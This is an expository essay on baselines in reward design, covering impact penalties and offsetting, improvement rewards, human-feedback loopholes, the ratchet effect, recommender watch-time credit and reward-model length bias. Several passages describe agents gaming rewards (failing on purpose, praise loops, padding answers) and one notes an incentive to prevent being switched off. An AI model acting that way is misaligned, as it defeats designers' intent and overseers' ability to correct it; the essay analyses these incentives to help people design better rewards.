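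Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learner for 10,000 episodes with each of 20 random seeds. They tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best results. On a scale where 1 means keeping the vase safe and 0 means putting it back, the agent scored 0 with the inaction baseline and the distance-sensitive version of relative reachability. It scored 0.98 with no side-effect penalty.

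### Penalising each change once

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back. At the moment of rescue, doing nothing would have left the vase on the belt, so the agent incurs a penalty of 1. At the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase off the belt, so there is no further penalty. The agent ends with 49, and putting the vase back would only add another penalty. Every measure in the experiment did well on the vase task with this baseline. The same principle applies to penalising the increase in waiting time at a junction instead of the running total.

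In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts at each step, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, both assuming the agent does nothing from then on. The breakage then counts against the action that put the vase on the belt.

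But the agent incurs this penalty in full when it sets the effect in motion, and it gets nothing back for averting the harm. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gives an example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car speeds up on a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The forecast includes a collision, so speeding up brings a large penalty. Once the car is moving, the collision is what happens by default. Running the light adds no penalty, and braking probably would, because it departs from the default. The agent therefore drives on, ignoring the collision penalty as a sunk cost, which is the standard advice for such costs.

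The stepwise baseline also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash, and almost any other damage looks small compared with a crash.

### When undoing an effect is right

Vika argues that agents should often undo what they have done. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, and a driver who has sped up should brake for a pedestrian. The rescued vase is different because keeping it intact was the purpose of the task.

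None of these papers describes the dilemma in terms of refunds, but doing so shows why a better penalty formula can't easily resolve it. Let $D_t$ be the deviation from the inaction baseline at the end of the episode, as forecast at step $t$. If the agent is penalized by the change $D_{t+1}-D_t$ at every step, then without discounting the penalties telescope to $D_T-D_0$, so reducing the forecast deviation refunds earlier penalties. Braking refunds the penalty for the forecast collision, and closing the door refunds the penalty for whatever the open door would have caused. But putting the vase back on the belt also brings a refund. Refunds give the agent a reason to undo every change, and removing them leaves it no reason to undo any, because the size of the deviation doesn't show which changes the designer wanted.

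Vika proposes putting that information in the task reward. The designer keeps the inaction baseline but rewards the agent for every step that the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. With a reward of 3 per step and a penalty of 1, the agent gains 2 per step by leaving the vase alone. If rewards are rare, the designer can instead restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives one, so that the vase is also safe in the baseline after the rescue.

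Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding every state in which the task is complete. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that comes with those states. Many tasks have no single moment of completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved.

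Stuart Armstrong makes a different criticism in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020). He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and the penalty measures changes in its ability to reach a red button that it has no reason to press. If being $n$ steps from the red button has a value of $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma = 0.9$, then walking from seven steps away to three raises that value from 0.48 to 0.73 and brings a penalty of 0.25. The robot does better if it first blocks its own movement towards the red button for a while. It incurs one penalty for the lost ability, then walks straight to the blue button without incurring another.

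The robot gives up some reward to rule out moves it would never have made. Armstrong's argument covers all three baselines, so switching between them doesn't close the loophole. The loophole comes from measuring impact by what the agent could do, which the agent can change by restricting its own options. A penalty for the broken vases themselves would give the agent no reason to restrict itself.

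### Beating one's own record

An agent's earlier performance can also serve as the baseline. Suppose a designer wants steady improvement and rewards the agent for every point by which it beats its previous attempt, with no deduction when it does worse. The table compares three agents over six attempts, with each agent starting from a previous score of 0.

| Scores | Total performance | Reward for gains over the last attempt | Reward for gains over the best so far |
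|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 8 | 8 |
| 0, 8, 0, 8, 0, 8 | 24 | 24 | 8 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 33 | 8 | 8 |

The agent that deliberately fails every other attempt receives three times as much reward as the agent that always does well, while performing half as well. Deducting points for declines would reduce the failing agent's total reward to 8, because its intermediate gains and losses would cancel out.

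Rewarding only gains over the best result so far prevents the agent from being rewarded twice for the same improvement. If $M_t$ is the best score up to attempt $t$, the reward is $M_t-M_{t-1}$, and the rewards sum to $M_T-M_0$. But the agent gets no reward for repeating a good score. If $M_0=0$, an agent that scores 8 once and then 0 five times earns a total of 8, the same as one that scores 8 all six times. This reward suits tasks in which only the best result matters.

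The video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* is close to such a task, since the player has to run to the right until the level ends. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduces a benchmark built from 58 levels of the Sonic games. The official score gives up to 1,000 points for finishing quickly and up to 9,000 for distance to the right, so every move to the left loses points. Some levels require a long detour to the left, which on one level takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds. So when Nichol and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, they rewarded only increases in the furthest position reached in the current episode. They report a "sizable performance boost" but do not say how large it was.

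A rough calculation suggests why the best-so-far reward helped. The agents act about 15 times a second, so a 20-second detour takes 300 steps. Suppose an agent goes left for 150 steps at one unit per step, comes back in another 150, and then makes new progress forever at the same speed. At γ = 0.99, which one of the algorithms used, the discounted official reward is −78 for the way out, +17 for the way back and +5 for all the later progress. The total is −56, so the agent does better by standing still, which earns 0. With the best-so-far reward, both legs of the detour earn 0 and the total is +5.

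This reward also prevents the back-and-forth loops seen in the earlier grid-world experiment. But it gives the agent no signal for when to turn back, and the better of the two algorithms averaged only 2,749 points when it trained on each test level separately, compared with 7,438 for human players.

### Praise that depends on past behaviour

People who train an agent with praise and punishment also tend to judge it against its past behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the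 first step of that route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good. Tiredness wouldn't explain the negative scores, because it might make trainers praise less but wouldn't make them punish the dog.

A learner that maximises such feedback as a reward has some reason to behave badly first and then improve, although the punishments for bad behaviour would weaken that incentive. Trainers also leave other loopholes. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), people taught virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house and keep out of the garden. With feedback from 36 of the 39 trainers, a dog could earn a net reward by walking up the path, cutting back through the garden and starting again. When other participants trained a single dog that improved over several days, their praise for correct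 steps shrank but did not vanish, and the loop still earned a net reward from 24 of the 37 on the last day.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues later had 180 people train real learning programs (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, 2019). Programs that maximised reward learned to stay on the path but often kept collecting praise there instead of entering the house. The trainers did not cut their praise to stop this. They had more success with programs that treated praise as a sign that the action was correct.

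MacGlashan and colleagues propose to treat the feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is already measured against the learner's current behaviour. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 while the learner nearly always picks the worst, and about −1 once it nearly always picks the best. The advantage of the best action falls towards zero as the learner adopts it, which matches the way trainers' praise fades. Their algorithm, COACH, uses each signal directly as the weight in a policy-gradient update and doesn't add it to a return. In this position a past baseline is harmless, as the earlier proof showed. (Some training methods for language models use a group's average score in a similar way, as a later section explains.)

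MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a small robot in five behaviours. In practice the algorithm also spreads each feedback signal over several recent actions, partly because people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is the advantage. They proved that a variant that learns in episodes converges.

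### Targets that rise with success

Economists call a related problem the *ratchet effect*. If a planner bases next year's target on this year's output, a factory that produces more this year gets a higher target next year. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models an enterprise that weighs higher rewards now against more ambitious targets later.

A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Let a worker earn a bonus of $b$ for each unit above the target and lose $b$ for each unit below it, and let the target move a fraction $k$ of the way towards the latest output every year. One extra unit earns $b$ this year but raises the target by $k$ next year, by $k(1-k)$ the year after, and so on. Over an unending future, the extra unit is worth

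$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma k}.$$

With $b$ = 10, $k$ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 1.8. If producing the unit takes effort valued at 4, the worker will produce it under a fixed target but not under a moving one.

When $k$ = 1, the target is last year's output and the bonus is multiplied by 1 − γ, as the traffic penalty was when the designer took differences. The best traffic policy didn't change because the whole reward was scaled. Here the cost of effort isn't scaled down with the bonus, which favours less effort. The same would happen to an agent whose reward combines an improvement bonus with an ordinary energy penalty. The designer can avoid this by fixing the target in advance, independently of the agent's results.

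*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory experiment. Competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. The evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) uses a dynamic model to show that the tests in earlier studies can indicate a ratchet effect where there is none.

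### Habituation and aspiration

Past baselines can also help an agent learn. People get used to good fortune, which psychologists call *hedonic adaptation*. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites evidence that lottery winners are generally no happier than other people, and that people's reported happiness during a gambling task depends strongly on how recent results compared with their expectations.

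Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, built this tendency into a reward:

$$f=w_1r+w_2\big(r-Q(s,a)\big)+w_3(r-\rho).$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, learned from past experience, and $\rho$ is a fixed aspiration level. $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ weight the ordinary reward, expectation and comparison, respectively. The agents looked for food in small mazes, and Dubey and colleagues judged them by how much ordinary reward they collected.

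In the simplest maze, agents with only the comparison term averaged 2,097 over their lifetime, compared with 1,322 for agents with only the ordinary reward. When every meal sent the agent to a random place, the comparison term alone averaged 772 and the ordinary reward alone averaged 383. When the food moved from time to time, agents with both the expectation and comparison terms averaged 2,846, compared with 840 for the ordinary reward.

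The comparison term helps the agent explore. A place without food gives a reward of −ρ, so its estimated value drops below zero, while places the agent hasn't tried keep their initial estimate of zero and look better. In a task without an end, subtracting a constant at every step doesn't change the best policy. It also follows algebraically that a standard agent would make the same choices if all its value estimates started at ρ/(1 − γ) instead of zero. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic starting values, but this may depend on which starting values they tried.

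The expectation term changes the reward by different amounts for different actions, because it depends on $Q(s,a)$, so it doesn't cancel when the agent compares them. Rearranging the learning rule shows that, once the estimates settle, the agent behaves as if its discount factor were γ/(1 + $w_2$). At γ = 0.99 and $w_2$ = 1, this is about 0.5, which makes the agent short-sighted. In a four-state example, the value of the food state settled at 100 under the ordinary reward but at 1.04 with expectation and comparison. When the food moved, the agent with the lower estimate had far less to unlearn and soon looked elsewhere.

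These benefits came with drawbacks. The agents that collected the most food were moderately unhappy, if "happiness" means the modified reward an agent receives. Agents whose aspiration level was too high became so pessimistic that they learned poor policies, and agents with many similar options gained nothing and stayed dissatisfied.

In a larger maze with scarce food, agents with only the comparison term became averse to the food. Each meal returned them to the start, whose estimated value fell with every visit, and one agent learned to take three steps to reach food right beside it. In the four-state example this aversion was temporary, as one would expect if the constant leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding the expectation term prevented the aversion, as did lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life.

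Dubey and colleagues searched for the best weights and aspiration level separately in each kind of maze, and the best aspiration level ranged from 0.9 in the simplest to 0.001 in the largest. A designer who doesn't know in advance how common rewards are would find it hard to choose a level. The standard agents also explored only by making occasional random moves, so part of the advantage might disappear against agents that explore better.

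## Time spent as a reward in recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs or posts to show a person next. Traffic controllers and schedulers lose reward as time passes, but many video platforms train their recommenders to increase the minutes people spend watching. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, call watch time a main goal of such platforms because it drives the number of daily users and therefore revenue. This reward may contain a backward-looking term, depending on which minutes the designer credits to which recommendation.

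### Minutes before and after a recommendation

Showing an item can affect how long a person watches afterwards, but not how long they had already watched in that session. Suppose a viewer watches videos A, B, C and D in one session, for 2, 1, 13 and 4 minutes respectively. The designer could credit each video with its own minutes, with all the minutes from when it appears to the end of the session, or with the session total.

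| Video | Already watched when it appears | Own minutes | Remaining minutes | Session total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 18 | 20 |
| C | 3 | 13 | 17 | 20 |
| D | 16 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

Crediting each video with the minutes it was watched gives C the highest reward, while crediting it with the minutes left in the session when it appeared gives A the highest. The session total gives all four videos the same reward, which is higher than the reward for videos in shorter sessions. Suppose video E opened another session, in which the viewer watched it for 3 minutes and other videos for 11 more. The session total credits D with 20 minutes and E with 14, although the viewer stayed only 4 minutes after D appeared and 14 after E appeared.

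This misleads a recommender that predicts a score for each candidate and shows the highest. If the score is the session total, the average for a video $v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total}\mid v]=\mathbb{E}[\text{already watched}\mid v]+\mathbb{E}[\text{remaining}\mid v].$$

The "already watched" part is large for any video that tends to appear late in long sessions. It cancels out when candidates are compared if the model receives the minutes already watched as an input, because the predictions for all candidates then include the same earlier minutes.

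In reinforcement learning, the result depends on how often the learner receives the session's total time as a reward. If it receives the total once, at the end of the session, then without discounting the return is the session's minutes, and every item has that total as its reward-to-go. The minutes before an item only add noise, as does any reward earned before an action. But if the learner receives the total $W$ for each of $n$ items, the return is $nW$. A 20-minute session then earns 80 with four videos and 400 with twenty one-minute videos, so the reward favours filling the session with very short videos.

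Crediting each item with the minutes remaining when it is shown excludes time already spent, but it tends to give more credit to items shown early. Subtracting the usual remaining time at that point corrects for this and turns the credit into an estimate of the item's advantage. If a session usually lasts 18 minutes, item A, which was followed by 20 minutes of viewing, gets a credit of 2 minutes. If viewers who have watched for 16 minutes usually stay for another 6, item D, which was followed by 4, gets a credit of −2 minutes.

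Rewarding an item only for its own minutes leaves out its effect on the rest of the session. A far-sighted learner makes up for this by adding later items' minutes to the return, so each item is again credited with the minutes remaining in the session. *EnhancedRL* (2024) rewards each item for its own watch time, for whether the viewer watched for more than ten seconds, and for likes, shares and similar responses.

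### Session credit in published systems

There is little published evidence on session-total credit. Several systems reward a whole session, but their designers rarely test the effect of crediting an item for earlier minutes. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024), for example, gives a short-video session a single score that combines the user's immediate responses to its items and how often the user returns.

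In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, a paper from Spotify and the University of Cambridge, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) come closest to a direct comparison. They trained PPO recommenders on simulated users built from the MovieLens film ratings. An episode had up to 30 films, and its total reward was the sum of their predicted ratings, so the experiment did not involve time spent. They distributed this total in four ways: each film's own reward immediately, the whole sum at the end, equal shares for all films, or shares chosen by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The language model was given the user's profile, the films and the total, but not the individual rewards.

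The language model's shares gave the best results, ahead even of the films' own rewards. This is surprising because the films' own rewards contain more information about what the simulated user liked. However, the test used a different ratings model from the one used in training. In an example session, the language model's shares matched the test model well, especially where the two ratings models disagreed, so the language model's knowledge of films may have corrected errors in the training rewards. The advantage depended on knowing the titles. In a second simulation, with anonymous videos, the language model's shares did worse than the videos' own rewards. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the harm done by crediting the past.

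Pinterest credits a recommendation only with what follows it. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, define the credit for an item shown at time $t$ as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-1}r_{t+i},$$

where $r_{t+i}$ is the value of the user's $i$-th later action and $n$ is the number of actions left in the session. Only actions such as saving, downloading or taking a screenshot have a value. In a live test on 1.5% of traffic, lasting three to four weeks, adding this credit for downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%, time spent by 0.10% and weekly users by 0.1%. Versions for search, related images and notifications also produced gains of 0.14% to 0.25% in their main measures. The comparison group's ranking model predicted only immediate responses, so the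 tests support counting later actions, but they don't compare this credit with a session total.

Online shops have a related problem when they reward recommenders for sales. According to *From Clicks to Conversions* (2020), most recommenders built to increase sales credited the last click before a purchase, without trying to work out which recommendation had led to it. Suppose an early recommendation persuades a shopper to buy a tent, and a week later the shopper clicks on the tent from another recommendation and buys it. The later recommendation gets the credit, even though the shopper had already decided to buy.

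### What the user would have done anyway

Even the time a user spends after a recommendation is only partly caused by it. Someone who watches half an hour of videos every evening will probably do so tonight whichever video is recommended first. The effect of a recommendation is the difference between what the user did and what they would have done without it.

Rewarding all clicks instead of only those the recommendation caused can reverse a ranking. Suppose a shop shows a phone case to people buying a phone, and 100 of them click on it, but 70 would have searched for a case anyway. The recommendation caused 30 clicks. An unfamiliar accessory in the same place gets 40 clicks, of which 5 would have happened anyway, so its recommendation caused 35. A recommender that counts all clicks would rank the case higher, even though recommending the accessory causes more clicks. The number of clicks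 that would have happened anyway differs between items, so it does not cancel when the recommender compares them, whereas minutes already watched are the same for every candidate at a given moment. A shop can estimate how many clicks would have happened anyway by hiding the recommendation from a random group of customers and counting how many find the item themselves.

The same question applies to rewards for *retention*, which are given when users come back. *AURO* (2023) reports that in a live app, the average probability of a user returning the next day was about 70% in one week and about 81% in the next. If the reward is 1 for each return, a video shown mostly in the second week looks about 11 points better at bringing people back than an identical video shown mostly in the first.

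Subtracting the expected return removes most of this difference. For a user with an 81% chance of returning, the reward is then 0.19 if they come back and −0.81 if they don't, which averages zero unless the session changed the odds. The expectation is fixed in advance, so subtracting it doesn't change which recommendation is best for that user. If the model's inputs don't include the week or the user's habits, subtracting the expectation also keeps their effects out of its estimates of the videos' effects.

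In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023), the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou measures retention by dividing the time until a user returns by a predicted return time, instead of subtracting the prediction. It caps large values, and a lower ratio is better. The division is meant to reduce variance, but it also changes how much each user counts. Bringing a user back an hour sooner lowers the ratio by 0.5 if the predicted time is 2 hours and by about 0.04 if it is 24 hours, so the same improvement counts twelve times as much for the more frequent visitor.

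A prediction used this way must use only what the platform knew before the session. If it also uses the minutes watched during the session, it removes part of the effect the designer wants to reward. If it adapts to recent visits, it creates a ratchet effect, because a quick return today shortens the predicted time for the next visit.

Wang and colleagues used the user's past at an earlier stage, to decide which actions to reward. They looked for behaviour that predicted when a rarely active Pinterest user would become a regular one. Clicks on images seemed to be a good sign when the researchers compared a day's count with the user's own history. Clicks became a bad sign when the researchers divided them by the number of images seen that day and subtracted the user's median rate over the previous two weeks. Users do more of everything on days when they browse heavily, including clicking.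 Saves remained a good sign on both measures.

These are correlations, and so is a finding by Wang and colleagues. Users who had just opened and saved an image on the home feed went on to view a further 7.8 pages on average, compared with 4.45 from the home feed in general. Saving the image may have kept them there, or people who save images may have come with more time to spend.

### Duration bias

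*Duration bias* is a different fault. People tend to watch a long video for longer than a short one that interests them equally, so a recommender trained to maximise watch time favours long videos. All of this watch time comes after the recommendation, so the reward contains no backward-looking term. A video's length is fixed before anyone chooses it, but it differs between candidates, so it doesn't cancel when they are compared, as elapsed session time does.

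Zhan and colleagues found this pattern in more than 20 billion views on Kuaishou, where over eleven months the recommender gradually showed more long videos. Their remedy, D2Q, has four steps:

1. Sort the training data by video length and split it into equal groups.
2. Replace each watch time with its *quantile*, the share of views in the same group that were no longer than this one.
3. Train one model on all groups to predict the quantile.
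4. Convert the predicted quantile back into seconds using the group's own distribution, and rank the candidates by the result.

The last step leaves D2Q with some preference for longer videos. Suppose the model predicts a quantile of 0.6 for both a 20-second video and a two-minute one. If that quantile corresponds to 14 seconds of watch time in the shorter video's length group and 45 seconds in the longer video's, the longer video ranks higher. This is deliberate. Zhan and colleagues regard the effect of length on watch time as natural and want to remove only its distorting effect on training, where long views would otherwise dominate.

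D2Q was tested on 1.3 billion Kuaishou views by measuring how often it put two views in the right order of watch time. A model that predicted seconds directly scored 0.684. D2Q scored 0.708 with all videos in one group and 0.715 with videos split into 30 groups by length, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from predicting quantiles instead of seconds. Grouping mattered more for the error in seconds, which fell from 36.5 with one group to 26.5 with 30. In a 24-hour live test with over 15 million users in each arm, a refined version raised total watch time by 0.75% compared with predicting seconds. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly, so the test provides no separate evidence that users liked the videos more.

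### Comparing videos of the same length

Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *DVR*, remove length from the objective as well. Their *watch-time gain* is

$$\text{WTG}=\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $w$ is the watch time and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for videos of similar length. If 60-second videos average 30 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, a 50-second view scores +1. If 15-second videos average 8 seconds with a standard deviation of 4, a 12-second view also scores +1.

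They compared seven trained models with a rule that recommended the longest videos, using data from WeChat Channels, a Chinese short-video service. The rule scored 202.9 for the total watch time of its top recommendations. Six of the trained models scored between 201.6 and 206.1, and random recommendations scored 117.4. By this measure, those six models had learned little beyond recommending long videos. Viewers left 3,679 of the rule's recommendations within two seconds, and only slightly fewer, about 3,550, of those made by the six models.

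DVR trains a model to predict watch-time gain without giving it the video's length. The model could still infer length from clues such as the video's category, so a second network is trained to estimate the length from the predicted gain, and the model is trained to make those estimates fail. With all seven models tested, DVR reduced the number of top-ten recommendations that viewers left within two seconds, by about 7% on WeChat data and by 10% to 18% on Kuaishou data. Watch-time gain improved much more, but that is less informative because DVR trains for it. The study had no live test.

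Subtracting $\mu$ changes the ranking of videos, because $\mu$ depends on the video chosen. It also makes the average watch-time gain zero for every video length. If two-minute videos on some platform are more interesting than ten-second ones, watch-time gain does not reflect this.

### Viewers who wanted more

Neither method can distinguish someone who finished a video and had seen enough from someone who finished it and would have kept watching. In *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that, among completely watched videos in two public datasets, the longer ones received likes and forwards more often. This suggests that finishing a short video is weaker evidence of interest than finishing a long one.

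They define *counterfactual watch time*, $w^c$, as how long the viewer would have watched if the video had been long enough. The recorded time is the smaller of $w^c$ and the video's length. To connect $w^c$ with interest, they treat watching as a cost to the viewer. Each second costs a constant $c$ in time and attention, while the enjoyment from each further second shrinks. With total enjoyment of $\omega\log(w+1)$, the viewer stops when the next second is worth no more than it costs:

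$$\frac{\omega}{w^c+1}=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w^c=\frac{\omega}{c}-1.$$

This viewer ignores the cost of the seconds already watched, which is the textbook advice on sunk costs. Zhao and colleagues then set $\omega=-1/\log r$, where $r$ is the interest level between 0 and 1, which gives $r=\exp\!\big(-1/(c(w^c+1))\big)$. With $c$ = 0.1, estimated interest is 0.37 for a viewer who stops after 9 seconds, 0.72 after 29 seconds, and 0.85 after 59 seconds. The estimate therefore rises less between 29 and 59 seconds than between 9 and 29 seconds.

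When a viewer stops early, training pulls the model's estimate of their interest towards the level implied by the recorded time. When a viewer finishes, the recorded time gives only a minimum, so training mainly raises estimates that fall below it. Medical statisticians treat patients who are still alive at the end of a study the same way.

On a commercial dataset of 36 million views, the method's average error was 6.8 seconds with one standard model, compared with 7.4 for D2Q and for watch-time gain. It also ranked videos by interest better, but Zhao and colleagues had no direct record of interest, so they defined it from watch times. Their definition counts every completed short video as interesting, which fits poorly with their finding about likes. In a one-week live test with 5% of traffic in each arm, mean watch time rose by 2.9% and the number of valid views by 2.5%.

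### Comparing with other viewers and with the user's habits

Watch time depends on the user's habits as well as the video's length. Some people let every video run, and others swipe quickly. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, that calculates two quantiles for each view. One compares the view with other people's views of the same video, and the other with the same user's views of videos of similar length. The second comparison removes credit for habits the user had before the recommendation.

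The method combines the two quantiles by converting each into a standard normal score, adding the scores, dividing by √2 and converting the result back into a quantile. A view longer than 84% of views of that video, but of median length for that user, has scores of 1 and 0, which combine to 0.71, or a quantile of 0.76.

On a public Kuaishou dataset of 1.4 million views, a simple network that averaged the predictions from both comparisons had an average error of 18.1 seconds, compared with 19.8 for D2Q and 20.3 for counterfactual watch time. In live tests on a large short-video platform, ranking by the combined score raised watch time by 0.32% and active days by 0.03%, and reduced the video skip rate by 0.86%.

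Comparing a user with other viewers of the same video does not measure how good the video is in general. Every video's quantiles average one half by construction, whether nearly everyone enjoys the video or nearly everyone leaves, so the score only identifies who likes it more than other people do. Comparing with the user's own habits keeps the information about general quality, which is a reason to use both comparisons.

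### If total time is the aim

Whether duration bias is in itself a fault in the reward depends on the platform's business. If the platform benefits from more minutes watched, a recommender that favours long videos serves its goal. Zheng and colleagues point out that short-video apps show advertisements between videos, so longer videos don't bring in more advertising revenue there, unlike on YouTube, which also places advertisements inside videos.

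Crediting D with the 16 minutes before it appeared is a mistake even if the platform only wants to increase time spent, because showing D again would not produce those minutes. Rewarding a recommendation for the half hour that a regular viewer spends every evening anyway would not help either.

A long video's minutes can also replace minutes the viewer would have spent on other videos. Suppose a viewer has 20 minutes before a train arrives. The platform gets 20 minutes of viewing whether the viewer watches a 15-minute video followed by 5 minutes of short ones, or only short ones. But crediting each video with its own minutes makes the long video look far better than any of the short ones. Counting the minutes remaining in the session avoids this error, because both choices start with 20.

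Recommenders can also favour long videos because of errors in predicting watch time. Zheng and colleagues found that models trained on watch time predicted too many seconds for long videos and too few for short ones. A recommender with this error will sometimes choose a long video that the viewer soon leaves over a short one they would have watched for longer. In live tests, D2Q, counterfactual watch time and relative advantage debiasing all increased total watch time, which fits this explanation. But these methods also changed how the models learned, so part of the increase may have come from better prediction in general. A live test that kept the model fixed and changed only the minutes credited to each item would separate these two causes.

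## Human preferences and reward models that pay for effort

Designers can measure watch time and reward it directly, but they often have no such measure for qualities such as helpfulness. Instead, they ask people to compare pairs of outputs, train a *reward model* to predict those judgements, and use its scores as the reward. Nobody writes a backward-looking term into such a reward, but the reward model can learn one from the judges' preferences, for example if they favoured answers that showed signs of more work.

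### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model gives each output a score $R$. The usual assumption is that a judge prefers output A to output B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the judge chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average of −log *P* over those choices, where *P* is the predicted probability of the choice made. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B.

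The loss depends only on differences in score, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change it. Any part of the score that was fixed before the language model began its answer therefore cancels, like the past term in the pump proof. Effort made during the answer differs between the two answers, so its contribution to the score remains in the loss.

The language model then trains on the scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the standard objective as

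$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this training. The second term penalises the new policy for moving away from the old one, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$.

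Dividing by a small β magnifies small biases. Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 for every token (a word or part of a word), whatever it contains, so an answer with 200 extra tokens gains 0.2. At β = 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real training moves towards that optimum but stops well short of it.

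The reward model scores an answer once, after it is complete, so a premium for length is a completion bonus that grows with past effort. The repair robot gained from padding only if the bonus per hour exceeded its hourly cost. A language model has no per-token penalty unless the designer adds one, so any length premium makes padding worthwhile until the penalty for moving away from the old policy outweighs it.

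### Two accounts of what a judge compares

In games and robotics, judges usually compare *segments*, which are short clips of behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, contrast two accounts of what these judgements express. Under *partial return*, the account that most researchers had assumed, a judge adds up the rewards within each segment and tends to prefer the larger sum. Under *regret*, a judge looks at how far the choices in each segment fell short of the best available. If nothing in the task is random, the regret of a segment is

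$$V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. Either quantity can go into the logistic formula above, with the sign of regret reversed.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. Suppose a scrape gives a reward of −5 and a crash gives −100. In the first clip, the car starts so close to the wall that it cannot avoid at least a scrape. It steers away, scrapes the wall and ends up safe. In the second clip, the car starts out safe and drives at the wall, and the clip stops just before a crash that the car can no longer avoid.

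| | Value at start | Rewards in clip | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive at the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |

Partial return scores the second clip 0 and the escape −5, so the formula gives the escape less than a 1% chance of being preferred. Under regret, the escape is almost certain to be preferred. The scrape was already unavoidable when the clip began, so it is a sunk cost. Regret removes it by subtracting the value of the starting state, which already includes the scrape, while partial return counts it against the driver.

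If people judge by regret but the designer assumes they judge by partial return, the reward model can fit their preference for the escape only by assigning higher rewards to the events in that clip, which include the scrape. The model could therefore end up rewarding trouble because judges admired a good recovery.

### What people's judgements look like

Knox and colleagues tested both accounts on 50 online workers. The workers first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where each move usually cost a dollar or two, hitting a sheep cost $50 and reaching the destination earned $50. They then gave 1,812 judgements on pairs of segments. Partial return predicted these judgements with a loss of 0.62 and regret with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means that partial return typically gave the workers' actual choices a probability of about 54%, and regret about 57%.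 Regret fits better, but both accounts leave most of the variation unexplained.

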